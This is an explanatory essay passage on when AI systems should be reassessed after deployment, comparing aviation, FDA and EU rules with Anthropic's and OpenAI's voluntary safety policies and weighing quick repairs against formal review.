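A system that stops learning before deployment fits the usual way of approving aircraft. Inspectors examine a fixed design, and the manufacturer classifies later changes as minor or major according to their effect on airworthiness. Major changes need closer scrutiny. If a system keeps learning after deployment, inspectors would have to approve the process that produces future versions without having seen those versions.

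The learned system still needs monitoring in service because a model that recognises runways may encounter unfamiliar lighting or markings at a new airport. The manufacturer has to define the conditions in which it expects the model to work and keep checking whether real flights stay within them.

### Developers' own schedules

Leading AI developers also have policies on when to repeat safety assessments. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months.

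OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and major changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights. It requires a new assessment if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

These policies are voluntary, and the companies can revise them, as Anthropic did. Fixed dates help because a report comes due even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a report every six months would be far too slow for a jailbreak that spreads in a weekend, so schedules need to be combined with other triggers.

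| Rules | Changed system | Changed use | Incident | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Significant changes outside an authorised plan | Major change in intended use | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No routine new review for most devices |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned changes that affect compliance | New intended purpose | Serious incidents | Any outside certificate expires after at most four or five years |
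| EU code of practice | Material change in abilities | Material change in use | Serious incidents and near misses | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Aviation | Changes to the approved design | Use outside approved conditions | Safety reports from operators | No fixed expiry for an approved design |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New frontier models | Major change in deployment | No fixed rule for a new assessment | No fixed interval |
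| Anthropic, 2026 | New frontier models | May affect the next report | May affect the next report | Risk report every three to six months |

A slow decline like that of the US veterans' risk score might not set off any of the first three triggers, because no single wrong score looks like an incident. Only regular monitoring or a scheduled review would catch it.

### The case for and against strict change control

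Requiring approval for every significant change keeps the system in use the same as the one that was tested. It also gives outside reviewers a chance to stop a bad change, such as the 2025 edits to Grok's instructions or the Claude Code changes that passed Anthropic's internal checks in 2026.

But a rule that keeps a tested system unchanged also leaves its faults in place. Almarie and colleagues found a median of 151 days from application to 510(k) clearance for AI devices cleared in 2024. Many of these were new products, so an update might take more or less time. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without good change plans, such reviews could delay improvements that would benefit patients.

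Whether it is riskier to repair a model quickly or wait for a review depends on how much harm the fault causes. Suppose a faulty model harms one patient a month, and a quick repair has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that harms 20 patients a day for ten days before anyone notices. Waiting 151 days for a review would harm about five patients, while the quick repair would harm ten on average. If the original fault harmed one patient a day, waiting would harm 151, and the quick repair would be much better.

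Change plans help with repairs that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new scanner, but are much less useful against attacks nobody has foreseen. For such attacks, a regulator could let the provider make an emergency repair immediately and require a full review soon afterwards. The provider would need to keep the old version and a complete record of the change, so that it could reverse a bad repair and reviewers could compare the two systems.
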